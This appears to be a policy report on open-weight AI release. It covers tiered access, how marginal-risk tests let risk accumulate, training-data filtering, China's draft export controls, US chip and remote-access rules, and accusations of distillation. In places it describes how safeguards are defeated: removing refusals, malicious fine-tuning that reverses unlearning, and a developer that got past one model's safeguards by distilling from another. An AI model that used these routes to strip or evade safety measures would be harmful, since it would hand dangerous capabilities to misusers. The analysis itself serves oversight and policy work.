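Meta has kept its strongest model closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that the company wants to keep Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, proprietary, and that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons. In early September, Meta still planned to publish Muse Spark 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

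### Tiers between open and closed

Withholding the weights also denies them to safety researchers and others with good uses for them. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer opens a model only as far as it can show is safe. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as biomedical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to sensitive data. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

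They want government AI safety institutes to lead the work on thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Approved downloads work only if every recipient guards the file, because a leak from one laboratory would make the model an ordinary open-weight model.

Tse and colleagues give a more detailed procedure. It covers only open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier, and sorts them into three zones.

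| Zone | Finding | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even after malicious fine-tuning | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, limits downloads to approved users, or offers an API while it evaluates the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line" for a type of harm, such as biological threats, from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Suspends or postpones the release |

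To place a model in a zone, a developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model fails if the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. A model that helps people break into hospital computers might therefore fail one year and pass the next, once hospitals had fixed the weaknesses it exploits.

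Under the framework, developers should simulate attacks on the weights, including malicious fine-tuning and direct editing, and give auditors full access to the model. They should also compare the model with existing tools and repeat the relevant tests after any material change to its training data, training methods or release method. But the framework sets no numerical limit and leaves developers to combine the results by judgement, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones.

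Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how capable a model is compared with closed models. A model that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive testing and outside audits, while one well below it needs only simplified checks. This saves effort on weak models, but it could become too lenient as the frontier advances, because an open-weight model well behind today's closed models may be more dangerous than the strongest model of two years ago.

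Z.ai, which helped write the framework, cites its GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This sequence delays uncontrolled use only until the weights are published.

### How small steps can add up

A marginal-risk test sets a relative threshold, which rises as the models used for comparison improve. Every release in a series can therefore pass the test while the total risk grows.

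Suppose a regulator asks novices to attempt a dangerous laboratory task with each model's help. With the best open-weight model available, 10% succeed. The regulator allows a new release if the success rate with it is no more than 3 percentage points higher than with the best open-weight model at the time. Five developers then publish one model each.

| Release | Novices who succeed | Rise since the previous release | Result | Rise since the start |
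|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | – | – | – |
| First | 13% | 3 points | Pass | 3 points |
| Second | 16% | 3 points | Pass | 6 points |
| Third | 19% | 3 points | Pass | 9 points |
| Fourth | 22% | 3 points | Pass | 12 points |
| Fifth | 25% | 3 points | Pass | 15 points |

Each developer can truthfully claim that its release added little, but novices now succeed two and a half times as often. In general, if a test allows a rise of *m* points per release, then after *n* releases the total rise can be as large as

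n × m

The limit applies to each release, so it doesn't cap the total increase in a year. The five releases take ten months if developers publish every two months, but ten weeks if they publish every two weeks. A developer whose finished model would raise the rate by 15 points could also publish four weaker versions first to keep each increase within the limit.

Imprecise measurements make the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their results have margins of error several points wide. A test that imprecise might not distinguish a 3-point rise from no rise, and the developer could report that it found no significant increase. They recognise the danger of a gradual build-up and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

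In the example, an absolute limit of 20% would stop the fourth release. The regulator could instead compare every model with the original 10%, and then even the second release would fail. The EU's Code of Practice partly guards against this drift by restricting which models can serve as the reference for a "similarly safe" model. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the accumulated change, but this is a weaker safeguard because no single developer is responsible for that change.

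### Whether withholding achieves anything

Defenders of open release reply that withholding a model achieves nothing if people can already download one that is just as capable. Criminals would use the existing model, while researchers and small companies would lose the benefits of the new one. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, anyone could still have downloaded DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.

Meta's results give this argument some support. In April 2026 the company compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on three sets of tasks that it regarded as obstacles to a real attack. The best open-weight model scored 56 on biological threats, while Muse Spark scored 50, and the two tied at 92 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led only on chemical threats, by 67 to 53. Judging by these tests, publishing Muse Spark would have added little biological risk, even though Meta had rated the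 unprotected model high risk. An absolute threshold and a marginal one can therefore lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

The defenders seem right about one developer's release. Their argument is weaker as a rule for all developers, because each then treats the others' releases as given. In the table above, none of the five developers could have kept novices at 10% by acting alone, but together they could have. The argument also doesn't cover the first developer to publish a new capability, since no equivalent is available yet.

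It can be hard to tell whether an existing model is equivalent. Zhang notes that measuring marginal risk requires an agreed baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

Two models with the same score can also differ in how easy they are to use. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, and how often it makes things up. According to Meta, Muse Spark Open is the first model in its class to run on two Mac Studio desktop computers. That might matter more than a few points on a benchmark to someone who wants to avoid renting a server that a hosting company could inspect.

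### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can also try to make a model safe enough to publish by removing hazardous documents from its training data, such as those on making pathogens more dangerous, so that the model never learns their contents. If this works, the developer can publish a model that is strong in programming and mathematics but far behind in one dangerous part of biology. The open-weight lag then grows in that field and stays the same elsewhere.

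The research so far is encouraging. Tse and colleagues cite several studies from 2025, including *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and colleagues. In these studies, models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models whose developers added protections after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

Filtering differs from "unlearning", in which a developer trains a finished model to forget something. According to Tse and colleagues, unlearning tends to hide knowledge without removing it, and researchers have defeated leading methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge for such fine-tuning to uncover.

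Partial filtering may achieve much less. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but was trained without these cuts to its biology data. With refusals removed from both models, they did about equally well in biology. A model can probably learn most of a subject from the half that remains, so the finding is consistent with the studies of more thorough filtering. But it shows that a developer can't assume a filter has worked without testing the result.

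Even a thoroughly filtered model can still understand dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. Attackers will presumably give the model a web browser, as OpenAI's testers did. The browser and the removal of refusals accounted for most of the biology gains that Wallace and colleagues measured. Filtering therefore protects best against knowledge that is hard to find online.

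No one has worked out which documents give a model which capabilities. Hacking may be especially difficult to filter out because it depends heavily on ordinary programming skill and persistence, which gpt-oss lacked when it failed OpenAI's challenges. Removing hacking data, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro, is therefore harder than removing virology data. Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users, since a biologist working on vaccines may need some of the removed data.

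In later work, some researchers try to avoid that drawback by training selected capabilities into separate modules of the model. A developer could publish the weights without the dangerous module and keep the complete model for supervised customers. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only at small scale.

### Who has to run the tests

OpenAI and Meta write their own standards and decide whether their models meet them. Other developers can ignore those standards. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders could not check.

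Companies can also reach opposite decisions about similar models. Özcan and colleagues contrast Claude Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic flagged as potentially risky for weapons development, with DeepSeek's R1. An updated version of R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks in July 2025, and anyone could download it. General benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 was not necessarily the more dangerous model.

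Companies that have a safety framework don't always publish assessments of their models against it. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta published no such assessment when it released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025, although it had a framework at the time.

No law in the United States or the European Union appears to set a capability level above which a developer must keep its weights private. The EU AI Act lets developers decide whether to release weights. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to disclose how they govern their models and reduce risks. Zhang concludes that on weapons and hacking, governments have mostly required transparency and have not prescribed particular technical measures.

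A legislature could make a release test compulsory and have it limit both a model's absolute capability and each increase in capability. That would stop American or European companies from publishing a model that failed. It would delay uncontrolled users only if the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models had to pass a similar test.

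## China's proposed export controls on its largest models

The Chinese government has more direct power over the best open-weight models than any other government. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in China, so officials there can block a release, whereas the EU might struggle even to collect a fine after one. If China stopped these companies from publishing weights, uncontrolled users would depend on weaker models from developers elsewhere.

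The effect might grow over time, because developers elsewhere also rely on Chinese weights. People's Daily Online's *Chinese Models Are Joining the Global AI Supply Chain Faster* (2026) reports that more and more foreign AI companies take models such as Kimi and DeepSeek, train them further and sell the results as their own products. These companies could keep using the weights they already have but would get no newer ones.

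On October 16, 2026, China proposed export licensing for its most capable models. Publishing their weights would require a licence, though officials promise to grant it automatically.

### What the ministries proposed

In Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The proposal would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and require a licence to export the other 26, according to a Commerce Ministry question-and-answer text reprinted in Ifeng's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Catalogue* (2026).

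The technical limits are in an annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through item by item. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

C ≥ 10^26, or S ≥ 2 × 10^12, or R ≤ 10

Here *C* is training compute, *S* is the number of parameters and *R* is the model's world rank on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. The first two conditions are fixed thresholds and the third is relative.

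Other items in the draft depend on a model's training data, regardless of its size. The draft would prohibit the export of models that a company trains on China's "core data" and then offers as a service. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes core data as "national key sensitive data". The draft would restrict the export of models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class. These items probably matter little for the open-weight lag, since developers can train general-purpose models mostly on other data. But a developer would need to know its training data well enough to be sure that none of it was in either class.

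The draft also covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It would restrict exports of agent technology that can split a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools. It would prohibit exports of agent technology used mainly in defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

### The items on hacking

The ministries would also prohibit the export of technology that AI uses to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry's spokesperson argued that such tools could be used to attack critical infrastructure and could endanger "the common security of humanity" if non-state or malicious groups obtained them. This concern is similar to the American and British worry about uncontrolled users.

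Unlike the three conditions for large models, these items address a particular danger. But a general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3, which built the working Firefox exploits, can have the same abilities without being a hacking tool. GLM-5.3's weights were publicly available by October 22, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

The spokesperson did not say whether a model like this would count as vulnerability-discovery technology. If it did, Z.ai would need a licence to publish a similar model. If officials also classed exploit-writing as malicious-code generation, Z.ai could not legally publish the weights at all. If the items covered only specialised tools, a developer could publish a general-purpose model that does the same work. How officials interpret these items may affect the lag more than where they set the compute threshold.

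### What the controls would leave out

Under the ministry's test, the controls would apply to restricted models only if the technology itself moved from China to another country. A foreigner who sends a question to a server in Beijing gets an answer but not the model, so the controls would not cover that use, but they would apply if the developer installed the model on the foreigner's own server.

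| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or other online service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version running on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Licence, granted automatically |
| Copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly granted automatically |
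| Copy on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The fourth row matters most here. The spokesperson said that new open-source releases would be among the exports that get automatic licences, and that companies could basically export as soon as they reported. If the procedure works like that, it would delay a release by days at most.

Even if licences were automatic, officials would know about each major release in advance, and they could start reviewing applications without a new law. Chinese developers could still sell foreigners access through their APIs, so Beijing could hold back weights without shutting its companies out of foreign markets.

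The exemption for lightweight versions could also let some capability through the controls. Developers often compress a large model or use distillation to make a small one that runs on a phone or laptop. The spokesperson set no limit on how capable such a version may be. The small model would be weaker than the original, but no provider could monitor its use if it ran entirely on the user's device.

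### What already applies

The catalogue was still a draft in October, but part of the announcement took effect at once. From October 16 until a final catalogue takes effect, companies have to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

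The duty applies when a company sells a technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, a requirement that fits a sale to one customer better than a free download.

Registration is not a licence, as Token Runner points out. The ministry learns about the export but doesn't formally approve it.

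Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed open releases and overseas licensing (its commentary appears in Wallstreetcn's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*). ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) dates the report to October 22, so the process took at most six days. The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner.

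Moonshot's schedule also shows no sign of obstruction, since the company published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by the date it had promised. But it set that date a week after the registration duty began, so it may have allowed time for the paperwork.

The public could comment on the draft until November 15. On October 28, Token Runner found no amended draft or final catalogue on the ministry's website, and on November 2, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. Neither source covers the period after comments closed, and the ministries may have changed the thresholds or the treatment of open releases since then.

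### Which models the thresholds would catch

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 3 trillion, both exceed the limit of two trillion. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 3.5 trillion according to TMTPost's *A Ten-Trillion-Parameter Model Is Bound to Be Caged*, but the article also attributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI, so its figures may be unreliable. The controls don't cover published weights, so Moonshot would not need a licence for either Kimi model now, but similar models might need one before release.

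The compute threshold of 10^26 operations would cover fewer models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of that compute to train, and that even GPT-5 probably fell below the threshold. Estimates for Kimi K3 vary widely with the number of parameters it used for each token. Training compute is roughly six times that number multiplied by the number of training tokens, so Kimi K3 would have reached the threshold after about 6 trillion tokens if it used all its parameters, but only after about 330 trillion if it used 50 billion. In the second case, it probably fell well short.

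| Model | Over 2 trillion parameters | Over 10^26 operations | Restricted if it were new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | Yes, reportedly | Unknown | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Unclear | Unknown | Depends on size and rank |
| Kimi K2.5 | Unclear | No | Depends on size and rank |

Whether a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro is restricted could depend on which tests count as "mainstream public evaluations". Ferra.ru's *Chinese AI Developers Speed Up the Move to Trillion-Parameter Models* (2026), summarising a South China Morning Post report, describes V4 as DeepSeek's first model with a trillion parameters. If V4 Pro has fewer than two trillion, it would need a licence only if it had used enough compute or ranked in the top ten. CAISI's results suggest it would rank fairly low, while DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggest a higher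 rank.

A developer could avoid the parameter threshold by building a smaller model and training it for longer. Moonshot would have had to cut Kimi K3 by about 29% to get under two trillion parameters. But if the smaller model were as good as the original, it might still be restricted for ranking in the top ten. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been restricted at any size, since the Artificial Analysis index that Willison quotes placed it second, behind Claude Opus 5.5.

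In practice, the draft would cover most Chinese models that could advance the open-weight frontier. It would exclude many weaker models, as well as models that are dangerous for a particular purpose but not large or highly ranked.

The parameter threshold is fixed, so it will probably cover more models each year. DeepSeek released its first trillion-parameter model in April 2026, and by November Moonshot had published one three times that size. The spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. If the ministries don't raise the thresholds, companies will eventually need licences for models that are far from the frontier.

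### Compared with the American rule

Like the Chinese draft, the American diffusion rule set a threshold of 10^26 operations and did not restrict API access. But it exempted published weights, while the Chinese one would require a licence for a new open release.

The Chinese conditions are also broader. The American rule applied only to closed models that met both of its conditions, and a strong open release could relax it. The Chinese draft would apply to a model that meets any one of three conditions, and publishing a better model elsewhere would change only that model's rank.

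Washington also sorted countries into groups. China's commerce ministry says its revision is not aimed at any particular country, and Yuyuan Tantian presents China's measurable technical criteria as an alternative to the American approach. But the draft isn't entirely neutral, since the ministry's spokesperson promised extra help for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

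The two draft rules could have a similar side effect, making it easier for a Chinese developer to publish a model's weights than to sell a private copy, as long as the licences for publishing really are automatic. Suppose a Brazilian bank wants to run a new restricted model on its own servers. The developer would need an ordinary licence to send the bank a private copy, and officials might take months or refuse. If the developer published the weights instead, it would get a licence automatically and the bank could download the model. This might slightly encourage open releases, though a developer that expected to earn more from private copies would probably wait for the ordinary licence.

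The two rules also differ in reach. The American rule extended to closed models that foreigners trained on American chips, while the Chinese one would cover transfers out of China. A Chinese company that developed and trained a model entirely in Singapore might therefore not need a licence to publish it there. If it developed the methods in Beijing and sent them to Singapore for training, that transfer could need a licence, although the spokesperson listed exports to Chinese companies' own overseas computing centres among those eligible for automatic licences.

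### What Beijing may want

One reading is that Beijing wants to keep its models open and is only building a system to monitor them. President Xi Jinping expressed support for open source in July 2026. The spokesperson listed encouraging open source as one of two main aims of the AI controls, and said that most AI technology could still leave China freely. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had changed the text in response to companies' concerns. The quick registrations also fit this reading.

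The first aim the spokesperson listed was to keep AI secure and controllable. The ministry wants to prevent "loss of control and improper diffusion", concerns that a government could easily apply to open weights. In July, the same month as Xi's statement, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, AsiaOne, 2026). Reuters also reported that Beijing was worried about the hacking abilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos.

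In a Straits Times column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so now. This seems the best reading of the October text. Open models have won Chinese companies users around the world, and Beijing would lose some of that influence by stopping them. It might accept that loss if a Chinese model became as good at hacking as the strongest American ones, because criminals could use the published weights against China as easily as against anyone else.

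China could restrict exports of its largest models for commercial reasons as well as security. Global Times quotes analysts who want to prevent core technologies from leaving the country. If Chinese models overtook American ones, publishing their weights would give foreign rivals the most advanced technology available, so China would have more reason to withhold them.

### How to tell whether licences delay releases

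An obvious measure is the time between a model's appearance on an API and the publication of its weights. This was twelve days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and may have been shorter for Kimi K3, which was released before the announcement. *Chinese Open-Source Models Reach a New High in Size* (People's Daily Online, 2026) had reported K3's launch by July 21, and Moonshot published the weights on July 27. Two releases are too few to show a trend, and a company may need the time for its own tests.

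A two-month delay would be stronger evidence that licensing affects the lag. If Moonshot had waited 60 days for a licence, it would have released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on January 3, 2027, and the lag at release would have been 124 days instead of 64. Licensing would be the likely cause if models just under the thresholds came out on time while restricted ones were delayed.

Company statements could provide evidence, because MiniMax and Z.ai are listed in Hong Kong and a long wait for a licence might be important enough to tell investors about. A final catalogue that removed open releases from automatic licensing, or made the licence depend on a safety test, would be stronger evidence.

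A decision to offer a model only through an API would be harder to interpret. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private before the draft existed, presumably for commercial reasons. A company might also drop a planned release after an informal warning from officials, or because it expected a refusal. In either case there would be no rejected application, and outsiders might see only that the best Chinese models had stopped appearing on download sites.

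## Limits on chips, cloud computing and distillation

The United States can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, but it can limit the resources the company has for training. It restricts sales of advanced chips and, since November 2026, has also restricted renting them abroad. American laboratories are also trying to stop rivals from distilling their models. These measures can only delay models that aren't finished yet.

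### Chip sales since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for exports of advanced computing chips to China. The government had already sent notices to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD in August (WSGR, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). The new rules also covered parts for chip factories and some foreign products made with American technology.

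The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since extended the controls several times. From November 2023, companies headquartered in China needed a licence for the chips wherever they operated, so a Chinese developer could not avoid the controls by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. The planned repeal of the diffusion rule left some doubt about this requirement until BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In December 2024, BIS added more chipmaking equipment to the controls, along with high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to store large models near the processor.

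BIS published guidance on AI training in May 2025, on the same day it announced the end of the diffusion rule. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a company may need a licence to supply chips if it knows that the buyer will train a model for a Chinese party and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance also covers Americans who help with such training. It would rarely affect an ordinary open-weight developer, because the chip supplier would have to know about a military use.

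The guidance also warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips could violate American law, since Huawei had probably developed or produced them in breach of export controls. This was an attempt to limit substitution, because if Chinese chips can replace American ones, the controls reduce Nvidia's sales without slowing anyone down for long.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its controls on sales of advanced chips to China. Its default had been to refuse licences, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and weaker ones. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists conditions such as sufficient supply in the United States and testing by an independent American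 laboratory. Sellers must also tell BIS about any remote users the buyer expects to have in China, Russia and several other countries, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

### How much of the lag comes from a shortage of chips

There seems to be no good estimate of how much chip controls have lengthened the open-weight lag. The simple formula given earlier, in which the lag depends on the logarithm of the leader's compute advantage, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. The figures below assume that the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year and that the change in the follower's compute is permanent.

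| Change in an open-weight developer's compute | Change in lag if efficiency improves 3× a year | Change in lag if efficiency improves 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Loses a fifth | 1 month longer | 3 weeks longer |
| Loses half | 3 months longer | 2 months longer |
| Loses nine tenths | 10 months longer | 7 months longer |
| Doubles | 3 months shorter | 2 months shorter |

If H200 sales doubled a Chinese developer's compute, the January decision would shorten that developer's lag by two or three months. This is only an illustration, because the number of chips each developer has received is not public.

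The formula predicts a lag of seven to ten months for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute. That fits CAISI's estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro but not Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days. Under the formula, a 64-day lag would mean the leaders had only 1.6 to 2 times as much compute as Moonshot. Their real advantage is probably much larger, judging by what the leading American companies spend on compute. Moonshot may have unusually good methods, it may have learned a lot from other companies' models, or the index may overrate Kimi.

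Efficient Chinese training is the best evidence that a shortage of chips matters less than it seems. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with far less compute. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that Chinese firms have kept releasing better models despite export controls. It concludes that the controls can buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. To show China's reach, it cites Chinese models' 41% share of Hugging Face downloads over the past year.

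Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls don't work, because that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, and large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips.

Neither argument is conclusive. Downloads measure a model's popularity, not how far it trails the frontier. A developer that does well with few chips would presumably do better with more, so the controls may have slowed Chinese developers even though efficient training shows they haven't stopped them. On the other hand, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls. Chip controls have probably lengthened the lag by some months, but any more exact estimate would be a guess.

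### The gap in the cloud

Export law was designed for goods that move, so the rules on shipping chips to China don't apply when a Chinese laboratory rents chips that stay in another country. For example, a company in Malaysia could lawfully buy several thousand Nvidia chips and rent them to a laboratory in Beijing, which could train a model on them over the internet and download the weights.

By October 2023, BIS knew that renting chips through the cloud could undermine its controls, and wrote that it was considering a response. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) describes how the diffusion rule's control on model weights partly closed this loophole, and how the decision to drop the rule reopened it. The rule would have done little about the open-weight developers of the time, because its control on weights exempted published models.

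### What the remote access rule covers

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

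A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. One that already served them has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

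The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban. The rule exempts the recommender systems that shops and social networks use. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from that requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

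Computing power becomes "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. With 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, the threshold comes to

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion = 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second

If a training run used 40% of this peak, it would complete about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. A model that takes *C* operations would then need

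t = C / (3 × 10^17) seconds

| Training run | Time needed just below the threshold |
|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^24 operations (Kimi K2.5, estimated) | 7 months |
| 10^25 operations | 13 months |
| 10^26 operations | 10½ years |

8-bit arithmetic would halve these times. Even so, the threshold seems low enough to matter, because a laboratory that stayed below it could hardly train a leading model in one rented data centre before the frontier had advanced.

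### What the rule leaves open

BIS adds together data centres that work as a unit, but a laboratory could rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected ones. It could use the rented chips for small experiments, serving customers or generating practice data, and keep its own chips for training. Unconnected data centres wouldn't suit a single large training run, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results.

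The licence requirement also depends on what the supplier knows. BIS expects data centres and chip sellers to investigate who owns their customers, but a shell company can be hard to recognise. BIS therefore threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and stricter export rules.

Chinese developers can still use chips inside China, including Huawei's and any H200s that BIS has licensed. The rule also applies only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it may not cover a Chinese customer that rents chips located in the United States. BIS can also grant licences, and if it did so freely, the rule would mainly add paperwork.

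How much this adds to the lag depends on how much compute Chinese developers rent abroad, and there don't seem to be reliable public figures on that. By the formula above, a developer that lost a fifth of its compute would fall another three or four weeks behind, and one that lost half would fall another two or three months behind. The effect wouldn't be immediate, because existing contracts can continue without a licence until February, and a model already in training may be finished by then.

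The drawbacks may appear sooner. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that, the day after BIS issued the rule, Beijing threatened to retaliate. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia want to sell to China, the region's largest customer, and National Law Review expected in 2025 that some would consider Huawei chips if that let them do so. If many switched, Washington would lose influence over those data centres, and Huawei would gain the customers it needs to improve its chips. Governments such as Singapore's and Brazil's may also resent being treated as a smuggling risk. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, which could worry companies that believed they were following the rules.

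### How one model learns from another

Distillation needs no access to the stronger model's weights. A developer sends the stronger model, the teacher, a large number of questions and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to write the same answers. For a question *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

L = −Σᵢ log q(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

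where *q* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student would certainly have written exactly what the teacher wrote, *L* is zero. After enough examples, the student also does better on questions that the teacher never answered.

The teacher can also write practice tasks for reinforcement learning or mark the student's attempts. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about developers who do this to a competitor's model without permission.

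The most valuable material for distillation is the teacher model's reasoning, which it writes before it answers. *Anthropic Reports Progress Against Distillation* (Xu, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A student that learned from the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one that learned from summaries scored 71.8%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for full reasoning in coding and defensive security.

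### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the companies allegedly got around this by using resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers and accuses more companies.

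| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Before February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
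| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

These numbers are counts of traffic rather than training examples. Anthropic alleges, for instance, that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the exchanges, and that DeepSeek used similar tactics. It also accuses SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a reselling service through a shell company. Anthropic competes with all these companies, and outsiders can't check its logs.

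When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this is typical, copying starts as soon as a closed model goes on sale. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public couldn't use.

Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that later built working Firefox exploits, it reportedly tried to distil the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable. It gave up because of Fable's safeguards and turned to another American laboratory's top model, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to mark the answers. Fable's safeguards may therefore not have delayed GLM-5.3 by much.

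### What Anthropic changed in October 2026

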